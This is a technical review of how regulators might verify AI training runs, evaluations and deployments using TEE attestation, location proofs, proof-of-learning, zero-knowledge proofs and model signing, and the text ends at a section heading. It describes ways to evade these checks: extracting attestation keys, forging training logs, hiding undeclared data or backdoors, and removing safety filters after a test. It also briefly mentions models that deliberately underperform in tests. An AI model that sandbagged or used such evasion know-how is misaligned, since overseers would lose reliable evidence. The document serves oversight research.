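Attestation is often weak evidence of time. RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al.) says that in many TEEs the only clock is outside the protected area. A protected program must then date its report using the operator's clock, so the date may be no more reliable than one in an ordinary server log. *D-GATE* (Meyer zum Felde, Reding and Lux, 2023) adds that an operator can pause a virtual machine or restore it to an earlier saved state.

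A nonce avoids the need for a clock, since the machine must have signed the report after the verifier chose the number. This works well for a verifier who is present at the time. But if the developer chose the nonce on 3 March, it can't prove to a regulator a year later that the report was signed that day, because the developer could have made up the number on any day.

RFC 9334 also describes epoch IDs, which a distributor sends out at regular intervals, like the pulses of a randomness beacon. A regulator could later match an epoch ID to a date if the distributor had kept a record and nobody could have predicted the value. Neither a nonce nor an epoch ID shows the latest date on which the report could have been made, so the report would still need an outside timestamp.

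A recent signature can also cover old measurements. A machine that started in January and answered a challenge in March may be reporting only what it loaded in January. Meyer zum Felde and colleagues note that standard attestation covers the software's state just after start-up, and that checking its state later requires extra measures.

### Reliance on the manufacturer

Anyone who obtains a chip's secret key can forge evidence from that chip. Some manufacturers generate each key outside the chip and copy it in, so they must protect it throughout the factory. Others have the chip generate its own key, and the secret part never leaves the chip. These manufacturers must then make sure they certify only keys from real chips.

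A government could also pressure the manufacturer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 survey by an employee of Ritual, a company that uses TEEs, argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys for their processors and that the US government could compel them to hand over signing keys. The survey labels this idea speculative.

NVIDIA's attestation depends on the company's online services as well as its keys. NVIDIA decides which certificates to revoke and which firmware measurements to approve as reference values. A regulator checking a March attestation report the following year would need the reference values that applied in March and evidence that the certificates were valid then. If nobody else had saved these, the regulator would depend on NVIDIA having kept them.

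A verifier can narrow its trust by accepting only particular machines, instead of every chip from one manufacturer. Birkholz and colleagues say this is often important because people who physically possess a device can attack it in more ways. A company might reasonably trust a server on its own premises but not an identical one that belongs to somebody else.

### The physical attacks of 2025

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 require physical access to the server, so it matters who possesses the machine. Two groups published WireTap and Battering RAM, which target an older generation of Intel server processors. In October, the WireTap team extended its work to newer processors with TEE.fail.

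The TEE.fail attack can expose the secret keys that sign attestation reports, which lets an attacker sign reports describing software that never ran. According to the Ritual survey, the researchers forged an Intel report containing nonsensical measurements, and it still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. Stolen attestation keys can also compromise NVIDIA's GPU protection and let an attacker run AI workloads without TEE protection, according to SecurityWeek.

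Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope, meaning that Intel does not claim its products resist them. AMD takes the same view, and SC Media reports that neither company plans to issue mitigations. According to the Ritual survey, software updates can't repair the weakness, so it will last as long as the affected hardware.

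In the Norway dispute, a developer that owns its servers would have all the access these attacks require. An attestation from those servers could still help rule out a remote intruder or a careless employee, but it would be much weaker evidence that the developer hadn't tampered with the record. The attestation would be stronger evidence if the developer had rented the servers from a large cloud company with guarded buildings, as long as that company wasn't helping it cheat.

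### Proving who holds the machine

A standard attestation report doesn't show who owns the server or whether it is in a guarded building. For example, Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, and the Ritual survey points out that anyone could run it on a suitable machine at home and get a report that looks just like one from a Google data centre.

Rezabek and colleagues propose Data Center Execution Assurance, which adds evidence from the cloud provider. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores measurements of a server's start-up, and assumes that the cloud provider has issued the TPM's certificate. The TPM and the processor's TEE record some of the same measurements, so a verifier can check both signatures and confirm that the measurements agree. The design also ties the TPM's signing key to the state of the server's own software.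 An operator therefore can't combine a TPM report from a real cloud server with a processor report from a machine elsewhere.

The team built the system on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and proved its security in a formal model. The design does not yet work with AMD's processors, which lack some of the measurements it needs.

The result shows that a program ran in a particular company's cloud, but the regulator would still need that company to say which country the server was in. The design also assumes that cloud providers will not tamper with their own servers, because they would lose more by getting caught than they could gain. This assumption is reasonable for a large provider with many customers and a single suspicious tenant, but much less convincing when the provider is the suspect or when the AI developer and the cloud provider are the same company.

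Intel is working on a simpler way to identify the owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud provider. The verifier matches the statement to the machine's identity in the attestation report. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, announced a first release of the tools, which extracts machines' identities as a step towards generating the signed statements.

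Some cloud companies already provide similar evidence. According to the Ritual survey, protected virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure come with a chain of certificates showing where they run, while Google's standard ones have no equivalent. The survey also describes Proof of Cloud, an alliance that shares its name with Rezabek and colleagues' paper. The alliance has people check in person that a provider controls particular machines. These checks don't depend on the provider's own signature, but would be difficult to do for every processor in a large data centre.

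### Adding a country to the report

*Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026) proposes including a location in the attestation. A satellite receiver or mobile network supplies the machine's position. The machine's TPM signs a hash of the position together with a nonce, the time, and a hash of the program that issues credentials to other software on the machine. An optional zero-knowledge proof shows that the position is inside an approved area without revealing the coordinates.

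Each new nonce depends on a hash chain of the machine's earlier reports, so an auditor can detect missing or out-of-order reports. This would help the regulator in the Norway dispute, who needs to know where the machine was throughout the test.

But the TPM cannot check whether the coordinates are true, so if somebody spoofs the satellite receiver, the TPM will sign the false position. Krishnan and colleagues advise treating location data as potentially hostile and comparing several sources where possible, but they assume that a separate system protects the sensor. They also leave methods for proving that a machine is near a trusted device to future documents. Their proposal was an individual draft submitted to the IETF, not a standard, and the March 2026 version was set to expire on 2 September 2026.

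D-GATE, the earlier design by Meyer zum Felde and colleagues, measures network delays instead of relying on a sensor. It is for companies that share data on condition that the recipient processes it in certain places and before a certain date:

1. The data's owner checks the attestation of a program in the recipient's TEE, then sends it the data and the conditions.
2. Before releasing any results, the program contacts reference machines that the owner has chosen. These machines also run in TEEs.
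3. Each reference machine measures its shortest delay to the program and signs a report containing that delay, its own clock time, and its recent delays to other reference machines.
4. The program releases the results only if the reports satisfy the conditions.

Because the owner chooses the reference machines, the recipient can't prepare unusually fast connections to them in advance. The design also gives the program a source of time other than the operator's clock. Some TEEs allow a running virtual machine to be moved to another server. The design must prevent the recipient from doing this, because the location check would then apply to the wrong machine.

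TEEs make delay measurements less precise. Across 10,000 repetitions of each measurement, Intel's SGX, an older type of TEE, added as much as 16 km of uncertainty, and AMD's SEV added as much as 39 km, counting both ends of the connection. Ordinary network delays cause larger errors. In a field test without TEE protection, a round trip between Paris and Madrid took about 18.5 milliseconds. Assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, this shows only that the sites were within 2,775 km of each other; they were actually 1,052 km apart. The researchers tested a simplified client and server rather than a full network of reference machines. D-GATE also assumes that nobody can extract a TEE's keys. The 2025 attacks made that assumption doubtful when a machine's owner has physical access to it.

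Customers can't use the manufacturer's attestation on many rented GPUs. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) combines network delays with a fingerprint of the GPU's memory timing for such cases. Measurements from 168 probes placed one NVIDIA B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out 11 false locations. With an earlier set of 30 landmarks, the method could locate the machine only to a continent and failed to rule out Reykjavik for a server in Sofia.

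The fingerprints distinguished two GPUs of different models, but the test does not show that the method can tell apart two chips of the same model. The probes also timed replies from an open network port rather than from the fingerprinting program, so putting both results in one certificate does not prove that the fingerprinted GPU was at the measured location.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

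More secure hardware could make it harder for owners to extract keys. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes putting each AI chip, or a group of chips, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. Everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could check it and sign claims about it. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism would erase the secret keys, including the one that signs those claims, and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

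Unlike current TEEs, the design aims to resist physical tampering, even by governments. It would also be open source so that rival countries could inspect it, and they would monitor the supply chain to make sure the finished devices matched the design.

The guarantee processors could combine detailed records from many chips into a simple claim, for example that a developer used less than a stated amount of computation to train a model. They could also verify a chip's approximate location and enforce limits on where it works.

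According to the proposal, some version of the technology is feasible, but several technical problems remain unsolved and early versions may have to compromise on security. The claims would cover only chips inside these enclosures, so a developer could still do undeclared work on other hardware.

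## Records of training runs

The regulator in the Norway dispute may also ask how the developer made the checkpoint it tested. Suppose the developer says it trained the model between November and February, using only a declared collection of text. This could be false if a different run produced the checkpoint, if the run also used other data, or if it took place at another time.

Published schemes for checking a training run have the developer keep a record of it, which the verifier can test more cheaply than by repeating the whole run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that routinely repeated whole runs would spend as much on computing as every AI developer combined.

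### What the record contains

Most of the schemes require similar items. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) calls the collection a training transcript.

| Item | Why a verifier wants it |
|---|---|
| Training data and its order | To repeat a step, and to see whether the data broke a rule |
| Code and settings | To repeat a step in the same way |
| Random seeds | To reproduce the starting weights and the shuffling of the data |
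| Checkpoints | To start repeating the run from the middle |
| Chips and computing time | To check how large the run was |

The developer doesn't have to hand over its training records during the run. It can publish hashes of them, have the hashes timestamped, and reveal the files only if somebody questions the run. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) suggested this for private data in *Proof-of-Learning*, so that a cheat could not submit a record first and make up data to fit it later. Shavit proposes that developers also commit to their settings and data before training starts. The developer doesn't yet know what weights the run will produce, so it can't invent settings and data to fit them.

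The developer also commits to the record before it knows how the regulator will test it. Shavit notes that regulators could keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, does not disclose all its methods. A developer could still timestamp several accounts of one run, as it could with test reports, but each account would need its own convincing checkpoints.

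### Shavit's plan for inspecting chips

Shavit designed a framework in 2023 for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs, including rules agreed between rival countries. It has three parts:

1. **On the chip:** at random moments, built-in software copies the model weights in the chip's memory to the owner's storage and logs a hash of the copy.
2. **At the data centre:** the developer keeps a transcript of every run. When an inspector finds a hash, the developer must supply the matching weights and a transcript that leads to them.
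3. **In the supply chain:** governments keep a chip registry, from which inspectors choose chips at random.

The copying has to happen at random times because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in other weights beforehand. An owner with physical access could also disable the software, but Shavit expects most such tampering to leave damage that an inspector would notice.

Inspectors need to find only one chip from each illegal run. Suppose a company owns 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips and secretly uses 314 of them for a year, which is enough for about 10²⁵ calculations. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, the probability that it saved at least one in the past 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. A randomly chosen chip therefore exposes the run with probability 0.00314 × 0.95 = 0.00298. To have a 90% chance of catching the company, inspectors would have to examine

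log(1 − 0.9) / log(1 − 0.00298) ≈ 771 chips over the year.

Copies made before the run passed the legal limit would not be evidence of a violation, so this calculation counts only the computing done after that point. Larger runs are easier to catch, and one about 13 times as large would take 60 inspections. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take about 24,300. Shavit estimates that roughly 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10²⁵ calculations among ten million faster chips worldwide, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

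Shavit's framework does not cover small training runs or older chips that lack the necessary security features. The chip's software also has no simple way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. More importantly, Shavit left open how to tell a true training transcript from a forged one.

### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

Jia and colleagues had already proposed a way to check transcripts in 2021. They were thinking partly of theft, since the owner of a stolen model could show how it had trained the model and the thief could not. Their method, proof-of-learning, works as follows:

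1. The developer saves a checkpoint every k steps, and records the settings and which data it used in each step.
2. The verifier checks that the starting weights look like random numbers drawn in the way the developer claims.
3. The verifier finds the intervals in which the weights changed most, and repeats the k steps from the checkpoint at the start of each.
4. The verifier accepts the record if the recomputed weights, W′, are close enough to the saved ones, W. This means that the distance d(W, W′) is no more than a tolerance δ.

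Jia and colleagues used two image classifiers to test how closely training can be reproduced. They measured errors on a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. For the smaller classifier, the error was 0.001 when they repeated single training steps, but 0.955 when they repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and data order. The full repeat was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model, so verifiers have to recompute short stretches of training instead.

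One checkpoint per pass through the data was often enough, and many developers already save that often. The check that the starting weights were random was also sensitive. Weights failed it after an average of seven training steps for the smaller classifier and one for the larger.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines a proof-of-learning log as valid if every recorded step can be reproduced within a given tolerance. Because this definition depends only on the record, a log can be valid even if nobody trained the model through those steps.

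Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) exploited this in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, producing false records with less computation than training requires. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, disputed how general that result was, because a verifier could defeat the forgeries by changing its settings. But their team, which included all seven inventors of proof-of-learning, then made forgeries that took less computation and worked across settings.

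A verifier who repeats training steps must allow for honest rounding errors, and a forger can hide invented steps within that tolerance. A forger who can predict which steps the verifier will repeat can make sure that those steps are sound. Fang and colleagues found that a tolerance scaled to the size of each change stopped every attack then known, but they could not prove that it would stop future attacks. They concluded that such a proof would require a better theory of deep learning.

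The Norway dispute is harder to resolve than a case of theft. Proof-of-learning aims to make forgery cost at least as much as training, which removes a thief's reason to forge. Shavit notes that a developer hiding an illegal run might willingly pay double. The developer also has the true record and can base its forgery on it.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues took up this harder problem with two new tools. One ties the run's random seed to its data:

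s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r).

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items of training data, r is a random number that the developer chooses, and ∘ means concatenation. The seed s determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document would change the seed, and with it the starting weights and data order, so a developer can't secretly edit the data afterwards to match its checkpoints.

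The other tool relies on memorisation. A language model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. Loss is a score for how badly the model predicts, and Choi and colleagues measure the effect by subtracting the model's loss on the text in question from its average loss on unseen text. Suppose that at one checkpoint the average loss on unseen text is 3.20, and the loss on the documents the developer says it had just used is 3.15. The difference, 0.05, should peak at that checkpoint and then fade. If it doesn't, the developer probably did not train on those documents at that point.

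They tested the tools on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which they trained for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. They also examined public checkpoints of models with up to a billion parameters. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training. Checking 1% of the data would take about 1.3% as much computing as the original run, not counting any recomputation.

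| False record | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Two separate runs joined together | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the earlier data after the join |
| Invented checkpoints between real ones | No memorisation peak |
| Claimed data left out of training | Too few documents with a peak |
| Undeclared data added to one segment | An unusually large change in the weights, which recomputation confirmed |

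Undeclared data is the hardest of these to detect. The memorisation test can't find it because the verifier doesn't know which documents to try, and recomputation finds it only if the verifier picks the right segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of data in a few segments would go undetected. That could be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody can trigger later.

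The seed also requires the developer to have its data in advance, which rules out reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. The regulator would also need access to the data, code and weights, although Choi and colleagues suggest using a secure cluster that both sides trust.

### Why two machines get different weights

Recomputation is harder because different machines can get different answers. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose two machines keep three significant digits and have to add 1,000, 4 and 4. The first machine adds 1,000 and 4, rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. The second adds 4 and 4 first, then adds the 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

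Different chips often add numbers in different orders, according to *Verde* (2025). Training repeats such sums an enormous number of times, and each step starts from the previous step's result, so small rounding differences can grow.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) removed the differences in training results between types of GPU. They trained at a higher precision than they needed, rounded the intermediate results, and shared the original trainer's rounding decisions with the auditor. Three types of NVIDIA GPU then produced identical weights for models of 23 million and 117 million parameters.

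*Verde* also aims for identical results, and has several servers run the same program so that a verifier can compare their outputs. This takes at least twice as much computation as running the program once, but less than ten times as much. *TAO* (2025) instead accepts small differences and sets error bounds for the individual operations in a model.

With identical results, a verifier could reject a record for a single wrong digit, which would remove the tolerance that forgers of proof-of-learning exploited. Error bounds work across different hardware, but they still leave forgers some tolerance to exploit.

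### Checking updates while training is under way

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to check a training run as it happens instead of recomputing it later. For every update to the weights, a recording program takes short fingerprints of the weights before and after, hashes the data, and adds the results to a signed hash chain. It also immediately repeats a random sample of the updates, typically 1%.

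If each update has an independent 1% chance of being sampled, the probability of missing all of 100 false updates is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 500 false updates, it is under 1%. The fingerprints make it difficult to cheat between updates, because a change that leaves them the same has to alter many weights at once.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by 11%. It almost always detected when data had been added, removed or substituted in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. In the same tests, the method of Choi and colleagues could not reliably detect added data.

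The main weakness is that the recording program runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it. That assumption may be reasonable for their purpose, a public leaderboard for research models, but a regulator has less reason to rely on it when the suspect is a large company with skilled engineers and full control of the machine.

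*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a 2024 project by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security that used attestation instead of disguised code. A server's Trusted Platform Module issues a certificate tying the machine's software, the training code and the data to the finished weights.

AICert was a proof of concept that covered only fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. It ran only on Microsoft's Azure cloud with publicly available data, and no third party had audited it. Aguirre and Millet planned to extend it to Azure's protected GPUs. They write that a verifier could use AICert to confirm that training introduced no backdoors, but they also say that the project had yet to address how to detect poisoned data. The certificate can show which data was used, but someone would still have to examine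 that data.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and what they cost

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. An honest party can always produce a convincing proof, while a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of proving a false statement. A developer could in principle prove that its committed data, code and starting weights led to its committed model, while keeping all of them private.

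Proving a calculation takes far more work than doing it, and training involves an enormous number of calculations. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compare several systems in *zkLLMPoT*, which is also the name of their own system. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) gives figures for another, VeriLoRA.

| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to make the proof |
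|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Training of a simple statistical model | 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus about an hour for the commitment |
| Confidential-DPproof | Training with a privacy guarantee | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 13 billion | About 4 minutes |
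| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 training run lasted 18,000 steps. Proving that many steps at Kaizen's speed would take about six months, and Kaizen's model had less than a tenth as many parameters as GPT-2. VeriLoRA handles a much larger model, but only for fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights.

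The zkLLMPoT design avoids this overhead by not proving the training itself. The developer commits to the model's weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. Because the weights are fixed first, the developer can't adjust them to the test. The proof doesn't show how the developer obtained the weights, so a model trained on forbidden data could pass.

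Liang and colleagues timed the main operations of zkLLMPoT separately on artificial inputs and added up the results, estimating some of the costs from measurements at other sizes. Their totals are therefore also not measured times for complete proofs for real models.

### The 2026 proposal for frontier pre-training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to make zero-knowledge proofs practical for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. They cite an earlier estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Their design proves only randomly chosen parts of the run:

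1. Before training, the developer publishes Merkle roots for its data and starting weights, and a hash of the model's design.
2. During training, it publishes Merkle roots of intermediate results at every step. Meanwhile, the auditor's devices hash the messages passing between the machines.
3. The auditor picks a step. The developer repeats it from saved weights, and proves in zero knowledge that the calculations match both the published roots and the messages.

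Without the auditor's devices, the developer would supply all the evidence and could invent consistent commitments for a run that never took place.

The team estimates that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Nobody has measured that total. Most of it comes from making the GPUs' results exactly repeatable, which added 1.6% to 8.2% in tests on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs. The team allowed 0.5% to 1.5% for the Merkle trees, but the code tested so far added 1.6% to 3.3%. Using the measured figures for both would give a range of about 3% to 12%, not counting making the proofs.

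One common way of splitting a model across GPUs would currently add much more overhead, because making its results repeatable with existing software cuts communication speed between chips by 64% to 89%. The team proposes writing new software to avoid this. Storage is a smaller problem. Each copy of the weights takes about 810 gigabytes, so keeping the last 100 steps would take about 81 terabytes, which is modest for a cluster of that size.

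The design doesn't yet cover runs spread over several data centres, reinforcement learning, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each input. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say the last two are increasingly important for the most capable models. They list 13 open problems and expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years, so the regulator in the Norway dispute could not use the method yet.

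### Three questions for each scheme

| Scheme | Did this run produce this model? | Was other data used? | Did it happen when stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's framework | Only with a reliable test for forged transcripts | Same condition | Roughly, if chips report to a server the regulator trusts |
| Proof-of-learning | Weak evidence, because of the forgeries | Weak evidence | Latest date only, with a timestamp |
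| Proof-of-training-data | Good evidence against known attacks | Finds large additions, can miss small ones | Latest date only, with a timestamp |
| Training Witnesses | Strong evidence if the recording program is intact | Same condition | Order of updates; a date needs outside evidence |
| AICert | For fine-tuning, if the hardware is sound | Identifies the data used in that run | Needs outside evidence |
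| zkLLMPoT | No | No | No; shows only that the weights preceded the test |
| 2026 proposal | Yes, if somebody builds it as designed | Yes, for large additions | Yes, because the auditor's devices observe the run |

Dates receive the least attention, probably because most of these schemes were first designed to address theft, cheating contractors or false claims about data. Dates would matter if a rule on training data took effect in January and the developer claimed to have finished training before then. A December timestamp on the complete transcript would prove the claim.

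A timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain date, but the record could be much older. A developer could therefore train a model in the summer and timestamp the training transcript in February as if the run had just ended. Recomputing training steps would not expose this, because the same calculations give the same weights whenever they are run. A regulator would need evidence from the time of the run, such as logs from the chips or an auditor's record of the network traffic.

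## Records of evaluations and deployed systems

With a perfect record of a training run, the regulator in the Norway dispute would know how the developer made its model, but not how the model performed in the March test or whether the system customers used a week later was the one the developer had tested.

### What to fix before and after a test

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) points out that a dishonest developer can invent a model's outputs or its score. A developer can also cheat with real outputs, by choosing the questions or the pass mark after seeing how the model did. To prevent this, the people running the test must commit to each part of it before anyone could gain by changing it.

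| Part of the test | When to fix it | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model (a hash of its weights) | Before the developer sees the questions | The developer trains the model on the questions |
| Questions | Before the model answers any | Somebody drops the ones it got wrong |
| Scoring rule and pass mark | Before the model answers any | Somebody changes the rule so that the model passes |
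| Outputs | As soon as the model has answered | Somebody edits an answer |
| Scores | As soon as scoring ends | Somebody reports a score that the outputs don't support |

In the zkLLMPoT design, the auditor sets the scoring rule and the range of acceptable scores before the developer commits to the weights. Liang and colleagues note that the rule could measure something other than ability, such as the gap between a model's results for two groups of people or how well it refuses harmful requests.

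Many tests use a second AI model to grade answers, and this grader can be biased. In a pilot study, *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) found that AI graders changed their scores on some tasks when the grading was no longer blind. The paper proposes that graders commit to their scores blind and reveal them later, with the record kept on a blockchain.

Keeping a model's evaluation outputs as well as its score lets an auditor ask new questions later. South and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that is much more accurate on white and male faces, which its overall accuracy doesn't show. But published outputs can help a competitor train a copy of the model, so some developers will want to release only the score.

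### Attestable Audits

Fixing the test in advance doesn't show that anybody ran it. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) run the test inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Their design is for cases where the developer won't share its weights, the auditor won't share its questions, and neither trusts the machine's owner.

1. The TEE starts from published software, creates an encryption key, and signs an attestation covering both.
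2. The developer and the auditor check the attestation, then send in the encrypted model and the encrypted test.
3. The TEE runs the test in an isolated area and produces a single combined score.
4. It signs a statement tying the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.
5. When a customer later uses the model, another TEE compares the model's hash with the log and stops if they differ. Otherwise, it returns an attestation linking the customer's prompt, the answer, the model and its score.

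The fifth step would help when a model causes harm, because a customer could show a regulator a bad answer and prove that the audited model produced it.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design on Amazon's cloud with an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They measured cost in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

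| | In the TEE | Same kind of processor, no TEE | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The attested test therefore cost about 48 times as much as an ordinary one on a GPU. Running without a GPU multiplied the cost by 22, and the TEE multiplied it by another 2.2. At these speeds, a test that used a million tokens would take more than six days in the TEE and about 80 minutes on the GPU.

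These costs are out of date because TEEs now extend to GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU version to cost about five times as much as an ordinary test. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a much lower overhead of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found the protection workable on a single GPU, but with a delay that users would notice, and advises against assuming the same overhead for every model.

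The 2025 prototype could only have tested models that fit on one GPU. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation also encrypts the links between GPUs. This should remove that limit.

Another weakness is that the tested model may not be the deployed one. To fit the model into the TEE, the team quantised it, storing each weight with fewer digits. Their design lets a developer deploy the original model, prove that the quantised one came from it, and offer the quantised model's score as an approximation. In the prototype, the quantised model scored 7.5 percentage points lower than the original, partly because the two runs used different context sizes. Regulators should be wary of treating such scores as interchangeable.

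The prototype also relies heavily on Amazon, which designs the TEE and runs the cloud. Repeating the audit on TEEs from several manufacturers would let the regulator choose which one to trust, but one broken TEE could then leak the model and the questions. Even a sound attestation can't prove that the results reflect the model's full ability, since some models deliberately underperform in tests.

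### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof can support a test score without requiring trust in a chip manufacturer. In South and colleagues' 2024 design, the developer runs the test normally and then makes a proof for each output. Each proof includes a hash of the weights, so anyone can check that the same private model produced every answer.

Proving a single token from a language model with just 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds (46 minutes) and required a 219-gigabyte key. At that rate, a test with 500 one-token answers would have taken about 16 days on one machine. South and colleagues suggested that a provider could give answers immediately and prove them later, or prove only those that somebody challenged.

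Proofs have since become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, another 2024 system, took 388 seconds for an inference with a 7-billion-parameter model, plus 2.4 seconds to check the proof. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per parameter and token. Its figures work out to about 0.4 seconds per token for zkLLM with a 13-billion-parameter model and roughly 15 to 24 milliseconds for Sable with a 32-billion-parameter model. Sable used a faster GPU and doesn't hide the weights, so only part of the gain comes from better methods.

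*Towards Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation but gives less certainty. The provider commits to all the model's internal values during a calculation, then reveals a small random selection for checking. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds and checking takes 12. However, the provider has to reveal some of the weights, and the method assumes that another model's internal values would be measurably different.

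Many of these proofs cover a copy of the model that uses whole numbers, because exact proofs handle floating-point arithmetic poorly. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that the provider doesn't run this copy, and that its answers can diverge from the real model's on long texts. The quantised model in *Attestable Audits* has a similar problem.

### Model signing and the files people run

Model signing can show that a released model is the one that was tested. The publisher lists the hashes of the released files and signs the list. In the Norway dispute, if the regulator holds the hash of the checkpoint tested on 3 March and it matches the hash of the file released on 10 March, the weights are identical.

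The hashes may also differ without any cheating. Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that people who run models on their own computers usually use a smaller, quantised file, often made by someone other than the developer. The developer's signature covers only the original weights. Whoever made the quantised file can sign it, but that signature proves only who made it, so a dishonest quantiser could sign a file with a backdoor.

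An outsider can check a quantised model by repeating the quantisation and comparing hashes, as the reproducible-builds movement does for ordinary software. This requires the original weights, the settings, any calibration data, and details of the software environment, because small rounding differences can change the hash.

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of one popular type of quantised file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Two contained no usable file. None of the other 198 recorded the software environment, partly because the file format has no field for it.

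Researchers could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from four repositories using the published information alone, though these repositories disclosed more than most. They then added the missing details of how the compiler had handled rounding and, for some models, how the publisher had compressed each part. With these, they rebuilt seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. A regulator could do the same if the developer cooperated.

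An approximate match would be much weaker evidence than an exact one. In tests, someone could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights, spread evenly, and the changes would look like ordinary rounding differences. A targeted edit could escape the statistical check altogether.

### The same weights in a different system

Even an exact hash match covers only the weights. Suppose the developer ran the March test with a standing instruction to refuse dangerous requests and a filter that blocked harmful answers. If it released the model without the filter, the hashes would still match, but customers would be using a less safe system than the developer tested. New tools, such as access to email, could also change what harm the model could do.

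Song lists other ways the provider of an online service can change the system, including switching to a smaller model when demand is high, cutting the model's reasoning short, dropping earlier parts of a conversation, and reusing an answer to a similar question. All of these save money, and a customer who sees only the answers may not notice.

*FlashProve-Next* is a single-author prototype that tries to cover more of the system. The provider commits to its weights, its hidden prompts and its rule for choosing each word. After each response, it proves that randomly chosen parts of the calculation were correct. If at least half of the calculation was wrong, the response would pass 105 random checks with a probability of at most 1/2¹⁰⁵, so even a provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would have a negligible chance of passing.

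Song acknowledges that, with these default settings, a provider could replace almost half the tokens in every response without being caught. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the tokens would take 6.6 times as many checks. Making a proof took 450 seconds on a GPU even for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. The first version leaves out separate models that screen the output, so the missing filter in the Norway example could go undetected. It also can't show that information from outside tools is true.

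### The audit trail of Ojewale and colleagues

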